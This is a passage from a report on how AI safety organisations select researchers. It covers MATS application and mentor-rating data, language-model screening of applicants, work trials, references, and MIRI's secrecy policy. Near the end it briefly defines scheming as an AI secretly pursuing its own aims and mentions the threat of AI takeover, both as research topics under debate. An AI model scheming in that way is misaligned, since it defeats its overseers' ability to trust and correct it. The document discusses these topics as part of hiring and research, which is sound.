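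In the next round, the Yale organisers admitted everyone they interviewed, which would show them how low scorers performed. MATS could do something similar by choosing a few fellows at random from the applicants who met a basic standard. A small organisation that hires one person a year could not take that risk, and would learn almost nothing from one random hire, so it has to rely on results from larger programmes.

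### How good the mentors' ratings are

A test can also appear useless because success is measured poorly. Mentors rated fellows on their skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts. Fellows who are good at one thing may really be good at the others, but a mentor's general impression of a fellow probably also affected every rating.

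Another measure of success is how reviewers scored the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts) and had almost no relation to later publications. Some disagreement is expected, because a fellow can carry out a good plan badly, but correlations this low leave it unclear which measure an employer should try to predict.

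MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that education, reported skills, the coding test and other application records together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The figures may be higher for the second and third cohorts because MATS also had reviewers' scores for those applicants' independence, publications, technical ability and motivation. But each comparison covered only 55 to 67 people. With seven predictors and so few people, random numbers would appear to explain a tenth or more of the variation.

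The mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour research engineering test as an outside check, and 87 applicants completed it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test. Both 95% intervals were wide and included zero. The test-takers had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction would have weakened these correlations too. The engineering test affected decisions, since the six people who received offers averaged 32 points and the 80 whom the mentors rejected after it averaged 22.

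Application records seem to predict publications better than they predict good judgement, and publications are easier to count. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. The analyst again tested each model on the same people used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 people. Having published before was the strongest single predictor in the two most recent cohorts. Employers can easily check this, but relying on it favours people who have already had the chance to do research.

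### What the choice of referee shows

MATS asked each applicant for up to two referees and sorted the referees by where they worked. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. The difference was smaller for machine learning academics: mentors shortlisted 11.3% of applicants with one as a referee and 7.1% of those without. The paper's text describes government referees as a bad sign, but its table shows that applicants with one did slightly better than those without.

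Some of this advantage has little to do with what the referees wrote. Applicants who can name a referee at an AI safety organisation have usually worked or studied with people in the field, so they have relevant experience too. Mentors may also know the referee and trust their judgement.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* repeated the comparison for 86 fellows in cohort 9, using mentors' ratings out of ten.

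| Type of referee | Fellows with one | Average rating with one | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| Machine learning academic | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| Machine learning company | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
| Academic in another science or engineering field | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |

Fellows with a referee from AI safety tended to receive slightly higher ratings. But among the 59 fellows with scores from the central reviewers, having such a referee explained no variation in ratings beyond what those scores explained. The scores included one for motivation, which probably reflected much of the same experience.

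The lower ratings of fellows with a machine learning academic as referee may reflect how those fellows were selected, so the ratings are no reason to distrust such academics. These fellows competed with applicants who had closer links to AI safety, and reviewers may have admitted some of them for technical skills that mattered less in their projects. Only nine fellows had a referee from another science or engineering field, so one or two excellent people could account for their high average. All these figures compare kinds of referee and don't cover what the referees wrote, which may well be more informative.

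### Applications written and read by language models

Many applicants now use AI to write their applications. MATS ran its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants whose writing it could analyse. It flagged about half the answers to questions on technical governance, but only 7% to 12% of the writing samples, which applicants may have written for another purpose.

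Pangram flagged some applicants' explanations of their views on AI risk as AI-written. Mentors shortlisted 5.1% of these applicants, compared with 9.7% of those it did not flag. Flagged applicants also had a lower average composite score, 1.47 compared with 1.69. Weaker applicants may rely more on AI, or AI may make their answers vaguer. Pangram can wrongly flag people who wrote their own answers and used a language model only to correct their English. An employer who rejected everyone it flagged would therefore lose some good applicants, probably including many whose first language is not English.

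AI is a bigger problem for tests because it can raise the score itself. MATS marked 24 people as having misused AI on the research-taste test. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the top group among those not marked. Mentors shortlisted only three of the 24, about the same proportion as in the lowest group. But any cheats MATS failed to catch would be among the top scorers, where mentors shortlisted nearly half. A high score on an unsupervised test is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it used to be.

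Employers can let candidates use AI and test how well they judge what it produces. The coding test in the following MATS round moved in this direction by giving applicants an AI assistant and about an hour and a half to write ways of evaluating a language model's output. The fellow who described the process found the instructions confusing and the assistant "frustratingly stupid", and scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom. OpenAI's safety team took the fellow anyway, after an essay and a 25-minute interview that included a presentation on a research paper. So a low score did not rule people out, but one case can't show whether the new test predicts research performance.

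Language models also did most of the early reading in the summer 2026 round. They graded applications and generated recommendations for each team of mentors on whether to advance each applicant. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares these recommendations with the mentors' decisions in 9,143 applicant-team pairings.

| The model's advice | Pairings | Shortlisted by that team | Share |
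|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean towards advancing | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Reject, weakly or strongly | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |

The model had recommended advancing 97.7% of the pairings that ended in a shortlisting, but it recommended advancing 91% of all pairings, so random recommendations made at the same rate would have caught 91% of the successful ones. The strength of its support was more informative, because mentors shortlisted strongly supported applicants almost three times as often as weakly supported ones. However, the mentors could see the recommendations, which may have influenced them, and the comparison leaves out everyone who never reached the mentors.

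Human reviewers may still predict performance better than the language model does. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* applied a simple version of the model's sorting to earlier cohorts and found that it explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, while human reviewers' scores explained about 17%. The comparison was unfair to the model because the simple version used only a rough count of each applicant's grades. Regrading the old applications with the full 2026 method would be a better test.

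Nobody has checked how many good applicants the automated stages removed. The first check and the composite score together cut 1,399 people before mentors could consider them. MATS could ask researchers to read a random sample of these applications without seeing the scores. If 2% of the people cut (28) were good enough, a sample of 50 would have more than a one in three chance of including none of them. A sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and would take 25 hours to read at ten minutes per application.

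## Trying people out on real work

A candidate who passes screening has shown that they can answer questions someone else chose. Research depends more on choosing the next question, and an employer can see how a candidate does that only by giving them real work and seeing what they do with the results.

### What colleagues can see in a trial

A test could ask a candidate to write the code for the experiment with owls and number sequences. In a trial, the candidate might run the experiment on two models built on different base models, find no effect, and have to decide what to do next. They could write up the negative result, repeat the experiment with more data, or ask whether the difference in base models matters. The team would learn more about the candidate's research taste from that decision than from the code.

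A trial also shows how someone responds to criticism. A senior researcher can point out a missing comparison and see within days whether the candidate adds it, finds a good reason not to, or carries on as before. Interviews show less of this, because a candidate can agree with an objection without having to act on it.

Independence takes longer to judge, because almost everyone needs help in the first week. By the fourth week, colleagues can see whether the candidate is asking fewer and better questions. A mentor should write down who proposed each new step, since this is easy to forget after ten weeks of meetings.

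The hiring rule from earlier gives a rough idea of what a trial is worth. In the example where a success was worth ten months of work, a failure cost 15 and the chance of success was 60%, an immediate offer was worth nothing on average. A trial that costs half a month, passes 90% of good candidates and stops half of the bad ones would raise the value to

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 = 1.9 months.

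If a candidate's chance of success is already 90%, the same trial lowers the value from 7.5 months to about 6.9, because it turns away more good people than bad ones. An employer can therefore reasonably skip the trial for a former collaborator and insist on one for a stranger.

There is little published evidence on how well trials work in AI safety. In the 2026 interviews about experienced professionals entering the field, one organisation said that candidates with impressive operations CVs had done surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background had excelled by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. Researchers need these qualities too, but this is one employer's impression of a different kind of job.

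### The forms of trial and who can take part

Longer trials show more, but they cost more and fewer people can accept them.

| Form | Cost to the organisation | Cost to the candidate | What colleagues can see | Who may have to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid project of days | Pay, travel, some hours of senior time | A few days of leave | First choices, speed, response to one round of criticism | People who cannot travel or legally accept the pay |
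| Trial of weeks | Regular supervision | Long leave or resignation | Several choices, working habits | People with permanent jobs or small children |
| Internship or fellowship of months | Months of supervision, with some research in return | Often a move and a break in a career | A whole project, growth in independence | Most people in mid-career, people who cannot relocate |
| Fixed-term contract of a year or more | A full salary | Job security | A second project, choice of direction | People whose visa or family finances need a permanent job |

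Candidates as a group spend far more time on application forms than on trials. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for a post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, while three people on a week's trial spend about 120. But each of those three may have to risk their current job for perhaps a one in three chance of a new one.

Visas also make paid trials harder, because an American visitor visa does not normally allow paid work and an employer usually sponsors a work visa only after choosing someone. METR (2026), a Berkeley group that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, said in an advertisement for an infrastructure engineer that it could probably sponsor a work visa exempt from the annual limit. An organisation might therefore be able to hire a foreign candidate but not to pay them for a trial beforehand.

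Unlike a written exercise, a trial also can't be assessed anonymously. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes a final paid assessment of five to ten hours, which staff at the research institute mark without knowing who did it. In a trial, colleagues work alongside the candidate, and they may overrate the work of someone whose company they enjoy or underrate the work of someone shy.

Some research jobs are temporary from the start. *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*, from the alignment group Timaeus, offered contracts at $50 to $100 an hour, based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000 plus about 30%. Applications closed on 24 January 2026 and work was to start by 1 March, so anyone who had to give two months' notice would have struggled to start in time. ACS Research's *ACS is hiring* offered one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000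 to $300,000. Such contracts may reflect uncertain funding more than doubts about the recruit, but they allow an employer to let someone go by not renewing their contract.

### How organisations run trials now

METR's *Careers* describes a short trial as the last stage of hiring. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit that works on alignment theory and once included METR under the name ARC Evals, usually takes people on as visiting researchers before hiring them. FAR.AI, a research institute with more than 40 staff, also tries engineers out first, according to its *Research Engineer* and its advertisement for senior research engineers. The table compares these three organisations with Apollo Research and Redwood Research, using what all five published in 2025 and 2026.

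| Organisation | Tests and interviews | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Some mix of a coding screen, take-home tests and interviews | About two days, in person |
| FAR.AI, engineers | 72-minute programming test, two interviews | Up to one week |
| FAR.AI, senior engineers | The same test, a short call, two one-hour interviews | One to two weeks |
| ARC, theory | Three-hour test, half-hour call, one day on site | One to three months as a visiting researcher |
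| Apollo Research | Half-hour call, take-home task, about three one-hour interviews, a final hour with leaders | None listed |
| Redwood Research | None listed | None listed |

METR has shortened its trial a great deal. In July 2024, METR's *Research Assistant* said that the last stage was usually a trial of a few weeks, and METR was still telling potential applicants this in May 2025. By March 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* described an in-person trial as usual but flexible. The roles differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks, and METR gives no reason for it. METR now offers salaries competitive with those of the leading AI companies, and people who can earn that much elsewhere may not be willing to spend weeks on trial. AI agents may also have made short trials more informative, since a candidate who can run several experiments in two days has several chances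 to decide what to do next.

FAR.AI gives longer trials to people whose work will be harder to specify. FAR.AI's *Recruiter* mentions only a half-day trial, followed by reference checks, while an engineer may get a week and a senior engineer two. It pays engineers for the trial and may find another way to test those who cannot do one. At its advertised engineer salaries of $100,000 to $190,000 a year, a week's trial costs about $1,900 to $3,700, excluding senior staff's time. That is much less than several months' salary for the wrong person.

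ARC relies most heavily on trying people out. It says most of its team joined as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks, and the requirements for hiring someone directly into a permanent post are much higher. In an October 2025 copy of its researcher advertisement, ARC expected to invite a third to a half of its visitors to stay permanently. At that rate, it would host two or three visitors, for a total of 20 to 30 weeks, for each person it invited to stay.

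ARC also takes fellows through MATS. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. If visitors get the same attention, ARC spends between 20 and 90 hours on mentoring for each visitor it keeps, including time spent on those it does not. That would be a considerable effort for an organisation that had four permanent staff when it published the 2025 advertisement, though visitors also produce research.

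The fellowship is explicitly meant as a route into a job. ARC's essential criteria include possible interest in joining full-time by September 2027 and the ability to do productive research without a formal problem statement. Its researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to state a problem, which would be hard to reproduce in a three-hour test.

Redwood lists no hiring stages for its permanent posts and directs people who want a fellowship to MATS or to Constellation's Astra Fellowship. MATS's *Redwood Research* lists 11 Redwood staff as mentors. They look for people who are fast at experiments, thoughtful and articulate about AI safety, and strong at quantitative reasoning. Redwood assigns projects by default but will consider proposals. A fellow on an assigned project can show good judgement within it, but Redwood will learn less about how they choose projects. This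 matters because a hiring mistake would be expensive at Redwood's present salaries, which 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* lists as $350,000 to $850,000 a year for an empirical researcher, or about $29,000 to $71,000 a month.

Apollo hires without a trial, although it wants people who can take a project from start to finish without close oversight. It looks instead at what candidates have already built or run, and asks for six and a half to seven hours of exercises and interviews. This is much easier to fit around a demanding job than ten weeks in Berkeley. But Apollo must use finished work to judge how independent a candidate is, and that work may have had a good supervisor behind it. Apollo offers no internships, but its staff regularly mentor in fellowship programmes, where they can get to know some future applicants.

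None of the three organisations that run trials says in these advertisements what a candidate must do in the trial to get an offer. They describe the sort of person they want. This helps people decide whether to apply, but it does not help a candidate on the second morning of a trial decide whether to finish a careful analysis or start another experiment.

### Three months or four weeks

When MATS Research interviewed employers in late 2025, some said that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring. They thought these would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

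A four-week trial takes a third as long as a twelve-week fellowship, so mentors could try out three times as many candidates in the same time. The higher estimate must assume something more, perhaps that mentors take a third to two thirds more people at once, or that they supervise for more of the year. A mentor who hosts one fellow at a time, in two fellowships a year, supervises for 24 weeks, while eight to ten trials in a row would take 32 to 40 weeks.

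Otherwise, each candidate must get less help. Suppose a newcomer needs five hours of a mentor's time in the first week and two hours in each later week. A twelve-week fellowship then takes 27 hours and a four-week trial takes 11, so the mentoring time for one fellowship covers only about two and a half trials. To fit four or five trials into that time, the mentor could spend only 5.4 to 6.8 hours on each candidate, which leaves less than two hours for the last three weeks combined.

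The employers may have had this in mind. A mentor who does not need a publishable result can stop rescuing the project and see what the candidate does alone. This would also answer much of the complaint about fellowships. If a mentor suggests the next experiment every week, six months may be no better than three for showing whether the fellow could have thought of it, while two weeks without suggestions might be enough.

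An employer still has to choose between seeing more people and seeing each one for longer. Suppose the first week is lost to settling in, and every later week gives a rough impression of the candidate's quality. If the errors in these impressions are independent, and have nine times the variance of true quality among candidates, the correlation between the average impression and true quality after *n* useful weeks is

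√(*n* / (*n* + 9)).

This is 0.50 after three useful weeks and 0.74 after 11. Multiplying it by the expected score of the best of several random candidates gives the average quality of the person chosen, shown in the table as standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Length | Candidates tried | Quality of the person chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.76 |
| 4 weeks | 10 | 0.77 |
| 4 weeks | 12 | 0.81 |
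| 4 weeks | 16 | 0.88 |
| 4 weeks | 20 | 0.93 |

With these invented numbers, short trials are clearly better if they cover four or five times as many people, but no better if they cover two and a half times as many. But the employer would have to go further down its list to find 20 candidates, and if that lowered their average quality by a fifth of a standard deviation, the advantage would disappear.

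The calculation also assumes that every week is equally revealing. An organisation may learn most about a candidate when their first idea fails and they have to find another, which may not happen within four weeks. This is a bigger problem in theoretical work, where someone can spend a month understanding the question. A four-week trial makes more sense for an organisation that runs quick experiments, especially if it then gives the one or two best people a longer contract.

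### Research contests

An organisation can also publish a research problem and offer prizes for good ideas. ARC did this in 2022 with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including things that people cannot check. When it was hiring early that year, ARC told applicants that its report on the problem was probably the best way to understand its work. An outsider could therefore try the research before deciding whether to apply.

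A contest is open to people whom other trials exclude, because entrants can usually work from any country, in the evenings, without telling their employer. It also suits the connectors whom employers find hard to recognise, because entrants have to come up with a new approach rather than work quickly on someone else's.

If 100 people each spend 30 hours on a prize competition and ten win, the other 90 will have worked 2,700 hours unpaid. Some will have learned a good deal, but a candidate who needs to earn money cannot count on that. Reading the entries at 45 minutes each would take 75 hours, and only people who know the problem well could judge them. The judges would see a finished proposal without knowing how the entrant reached it, how much help the entrant had, or what the entrant would do if someone found a flaw. Inviting entrants to revise their work after criticism would show some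 of this.

The contest cannot have led to many lasting appointments at ARC itself, which had only four permanent team members when it advertised in 2025. By then ARC assessed applicants for theorist roles through a test, a call and a day on site, with no contest. ARC may still have found collaborators or useful ideas through the prize, and a research contest should not be judged only by the number of people hired.

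### How trials go wrong

One senior professional interviewed in 2026 went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate said that a more senior post in another industry would have required less. Another candidate spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know their earlier work. Both accounts come only from the candidates. The jobs may not have been in research, but a research group could easily make the same mistakes.

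A slow hiring process can leave the employer with a weaker choice than it had at the start, because the strongest candidates are likely to have other offers and drop out first. An organisation that is afraid of a failed hire may still see little harm in adding another stage. In the eight-month process, the tests took only eight hours, so the candidate must have spent most of the time waiting. Apollo aims for successful candidates to start work within three months of applying, which at least helps them plan.

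A trial can also go badly because of the project. Someone who waits three days for access to computers, or is given a question that a colleague already knows is hopeless, will seem unproductive. If the organisation gives the next candidate a better project, it may hire the luckier of the two. It can reduce this risk by having a member of staff try a small project first, giving that same project to several candidates, and then letting each one choose how to extend it.

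Ending the arrangement needs as much care. In the 2023 debate about Redwood, a former contractor wrote that they had learned from an automated email that their short-term contract had ended early. They said they had contacted several staff members to ask whether they had been dismissed, and got no reply. The contractor thought this was very uncharacteristic of Redwood and remained optimistic about the organisation. After talking to Buck Shlegeris, they added that it seemed to have been a communication problem. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how Redwood treated people in general, but it shows how easily poor communication can leave someone on a temporary contract unsure whether they still have work.

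### Terms to state in advance

Many of these problems take little effort to prevent. When Redwood announced an earlier research programme, a prospective applicant had to ask whether participants would choose their own research or work with staff, and whether they needed to bring plans. Redwood now answers the first question for MATS applicants before they apply. *Our technical hiring process* (2023), from the AI company Generally Intelligent, told applicants that a person would read every application and that a reply should take about a week, though it might take longer at busy times.

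Before a candidate takes leave or buys a ticket, a small organisation should put the following in writing:

- the dates, the expected hours, the pay and who covers travel, with an alternative for people who cannot legally accept pay or cannot come
- who chooses the project, who will supervise it, and how much help the candidate can expect
- whether the candidate may use AI agents, and whether they must be able to explain all the code
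- who will judge the work and what would lead to an offer, including how they will weigh a sound negative result against a quick positive one
- how many posts are open, how many other people are on trial, and what share of earlier trials ended in an offer
- any serious doubt the organisation already has about the candidate, which might have saved MIRI's unsuccessful applicant a flight after his two-day project
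- the date of the decision, and whether the organisation may extend the trial instead of deciding
- how either side can end the arrangement early, with how much notice and pay, and which person will tell the candidate
- whether the candidate can publish the work, put their name on it, and ask for feedback or a reference afterwards

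## References, confidentiality and shared background

A candidate who does well in a trial can usually ask for a reference, and the next employer may give it more weight than anything else in the application. AI safety is a small field, so the employer and the referee often know each other, and hearing "I trust her" in a short phone call can settle the hiring decision. The referee might mean that she can do the work, that she will keep confidences, or that she wants what the organisation wants. People can deserve one kind of trust without the others. For example, an excellent engineer may talk too freely about unpublished results, and a discreet colleague who is very worried about AI risk may write poor code.

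| What the employer believes | Evidence that bears on it | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person can do the work | Work tests, trials, reports from supervisors | Weeks to a year or more |
| The person will keep confidences | Earlier jobs with private material, what they reveal about past employers | At once, or never |
| The person shares the organisation's aims | Projects they chose freely, jobs they turned down, how they argue about the organisation's plans | Often years |

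Employers have little evidence of a candidate's discretion, because nobody notices the secrets a person keeps and many applicants have never had an important one to keep. Candidates' aims are hard to check because they can guess what the employer hopes to hear. One person in the 2026 interviews with professionals trying to enter the field had tried describing the same experience in different ways, depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about aims or ability.

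### Why employers prefer a calibrated reference

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 learned most about a candidate from having worked with them or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, and ranked both above credentials, interviews and even publications. An interview lasts an hour, and a paper does not show which author had the idea or how often a supervisor rescued the project, whereas someone who worked with the candidate for three months knows both.

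A calibrated reference comes from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows. General academic praise is much less useful. One person complained in the interviews that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Suppose one in five shortlisted candidates could do the job. A generous referee gives the warmest recommendation to 90% of good candidates and 80% of the others. A strict referee gives it to 50% of good candidates and 5% of the others.

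| Who gave the warmest recommendation | Chance that the candidate is good |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no reference yet) | 20% |
| The generous referee | 22% |
| The strict referee | 71% |
| A stranger, equally likely to be generous or strict | 29% |

The strict referee's letter is very useful to an employer who knows how strict the referee is, but of little use to others. A candidate from another field may therefore benefit little from having an equally demanding supervisor. This may partly explain why MATS mentors shortlisted applicants with a referee in AI safety so much more often than other applicants. An employer who hired only on the strict referee's warmest recommendation would also miss half of the good candidates.

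A referee who expects to recommend more people to the same employer has a reason to be honest, but may also want to find a job for a likeable fellow or keep a good one. Two referees from the same office have probably discussed the candidate, in which case the second letter adds little.

### Standard reports from mentors

MATS Research proposes that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication, independence and other important qualities. Employers could then compare fellows without having to know somebody who knew the mentor.

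The headings alone would not make the reports calibrated. In MATS's records, a single general impression seems to account for most of the variation in mentors' ratings, so four marks may give little more information than one. Mentors would also have a reason to be kind once employers used the reports to decide whom to hire. A programme could limit both problems by asking mentors to describe events as well as give marks, such as who proposed the last three experiments and what the fellow did when one failed. It could also state how often each mentor had given each mark. With only four or five previous fellows per mentor, these records would be a rough guide, and the programme would have to compare mentors with one another.

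In a field with few employers, a harsh report could keep hurting a fellow's job prospects, so fellows should be able to read their reports and add a reply. Letting them decide whether to send the report would help less, since employers would soon become suspicious of anyone who withheld it.

### The chain of trust at MATS

The value of a mentor's report depends on the mentor, and MATS has to choose among many. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for about 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept 80. MATS calls its solution a "chain of trust". It selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. MATS staff have a say at every stage but don't have to be experts in every branch of the field.

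MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. These advisers worked at non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. They mostly rated applicants in their own areas, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants rated at least seven out of ten. It also accepted some rated between five and seven to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers shared biases. It used former fellows' ratings to help decide how many places to give each returning mentor.

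The chain lets a funder or employer learn something about a fellow whose mentor they have never met, but it can also pass on mistakes. If most advisers underrate a line of research, fewer of its researchers become mentors and fewer fellows learn it, so fewer people can speak up for it a few years later. In the winter round, MATS accepted a relatively small share of applicants from interpretability and a relatively large share from evaluations and from oversight and control. The published totals do not show whether the interpretability applicants were weaker or the advisers were less interested in their subject.

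MATS did not name the advisers and listed only the kinds of places where they worked. One commenter objected that this gave readers almost no way to judge them, and that names would earn more trust and make somebody accountable. But anonymity makes it easier to be frank about a colleague. MATS could publish the names and keep the individual ratings private, although in some small subfields people would guess who had rated them.

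### MIRI's decision not to publish

In a November 2018 update that invited engineers to apply, Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release one, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

He gave several reasons. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and its ideas were still half-formed. He compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed their content in a few equations. Few people would benefit from reading MIRI's notes, and explaining them would slow the work down.

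Soares also worried that the ideas might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Some discoveries carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the rounding errors in a computer's calculations but does not make the calculations faster. Probability theory, by contrast, eventually helped people invent modern machine learning. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble.

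The same worry affected researchers before they had any results. Soares and others noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. At private retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely. These are self-reports, and MIRI gave no measure of whether the researchers solved more problems.

Soares expected keeping research private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because open work lets outsiders and staff collaborate and find out whether they work well together. MIRI would also get less criticism from visiting scientists, and donors would struggle to tell whether its work deserved support. A donor who sees no papers cannot distinguish a group that has made dangerous discoveries from one that has made none. An organisation could let a few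 independent experts read its private work and report whether they found it worthwhile, but donors would then have to trust the experts.

New staff had to give up the usual expectation of publishing, and move to Berkeley for the most exciting projects, before they knew what they would be working on. Soares told people who were not excited by MIRI's earlier published theories that they probably would not like the new work either. This advice was more useful to mathematicians than to engineers. Secrecy can also hurt staff when they leave, since someone with three years of unpublished research depends almost entirely on references from colleagues.

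### Judging a private employer from outside

Candidates had little else to judge MIRI by. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next* (2022), Viktoriya describes applying for a software engineering post from Russia. She did well on the opening quiz, but a week later MIRI rejected her and sent a list of tasks that might change its mind. Each looked like about a week's work. She completed one instead of applying elsewhere before that year's deadline for American work visas. Two months later the recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact. He had not contacted her by the time she published her account.

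She came to suspect that MIRI no longer needed programmers and was using the pandemic as an excuse. MIRI did stop pursuing engineering-heavy research as its main effort at the end of that year, which fits her theory. But a former staff member replied that MIRI had a system for tracking applications and nobody assigned to check for forgotten ones. Applicants the staff did not know how to assess often waited a long time or never got an answer. Disorganisation could therefore explain much of what happened to her.

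With no research to read, Viktoriya tried to judge MIRI by its website, parts of which were years out of date. She found that MIRI had advertised its need for Haskell programmers on social media but not on its careers page. She could find a handful of personal stories about the atmosphere inside MIRI, and two favourable reviews on a jobs site. She recognised that people with bad experiences may be more likely to write about them.

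### Jessica Taylor's account of working at MIRI

The most critical of these stories is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She says that MIRI already had some secret projects before the 2018 policy, and told researchers not even to ask what their colleagues were working on, since the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because open discussion could bring it closer.

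In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argues that staff and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the evidence they needed was also secret. (An infohazard is information that may cause harm if it spreads.) This is her strongest point, and it holds even if everyone acted in good faith. A rule against asking about colleagues' projects would also have made references less reliable, because researchers would have seen less of one another's work.

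Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believes that secrecy and pressure at MIRI contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out the influence of a circle of MIRI's critics to which she belonged, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. Taylor answered that she had noticed problems at MIRI before she spoke much with that circle. Readers cannot tell from the exchange what caused her illness, but the argument about secrecy does not depend on the cause.

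Soares, her former manager, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood several conversations. She had written, for instance, that he often said "we" must carry out a particular plan involving advanced nanotechnology. He said he had offered the plan as his best concrete idea so far, without much confidence, and that "we" meant humanity. He remembered frequent misunderstandings of this kind before she left. His reply did not go through her other claims one by one or mention the rule against asking questions, so it neither confirms nor refutes that rule. Taylor edited her essay to link to his reply.

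Taylor's account is one person's memory, published about four years after the events, and she says fear was a large part of the reason for the delay. Candidates in 2018 could not have read it or Soares's reply. Soares was reluctant to reply because former employees might conclude that any complaint would bring a public rebuttal. Taylor also wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

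### The case against hiring through networks

Employers who cannot easily test a stranger's aims or discretion tend to prefer people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was selecting people for a new team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that taking on someone familiar was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". The article describes funders, researchers and their friends and partners living and working close together in a few cities. METR, for example, has hired people from the movement's grantmakers and career advisers. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

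Newcomers can be at a disadvantage even when an employer means to be fair. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community. Candidates did better if they had attended its events, joined its programmes and used its vocabulary. Someone who had spent 15 years running difficult projects elsewhere would have had little chance to do so. One recruiter had to screen people for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, none of which had an agreed definition.

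Employers can also misread outsiders' experience. Three organisations in the interviews found credentials from other fields hard to interpret. A reader with more than 20 years in public health said that several people in AI safety had described former government staff as too rigid and rule-bound. But the reader's own work had mostly involved making decisions about new problems with too little information, which is fairly close to what AI safety employers say they want.

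Candidates who notice these problems have good reason to keep quiet. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it might later act as a referee and was in close contact with other employers. The pressure to conform may continue after hiring. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has traditionally excluded the public by design. An anonymous reader's comment on Transformer, which is weak evidence, claims that staff who do not expect doom are made to "feel crazy or ostracized". Taylor similarly thought that MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had been the sort of person to trust her own judgement over the organisation's.

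The most serious danger for research is a mistake that everyone in the organisation shares. Transformer cites researchers who worry about studies of scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compare these studies to attempts to teach apes language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped for a result were too ready to see one. A small, overlapping group of authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers on scheming. If a team hires only people who agree with it, even a careful new reader may miss the same error as everyone else, and if the team also publishes nothing, outsiders have no chance to find it.

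There is some evidence that the field is less uniform than this suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected. Established experts can disagree more safely than applicants, though. An employer that rejects newcomers for unusual opinions may be asking them for more agreement than exists among its senior colleagues.

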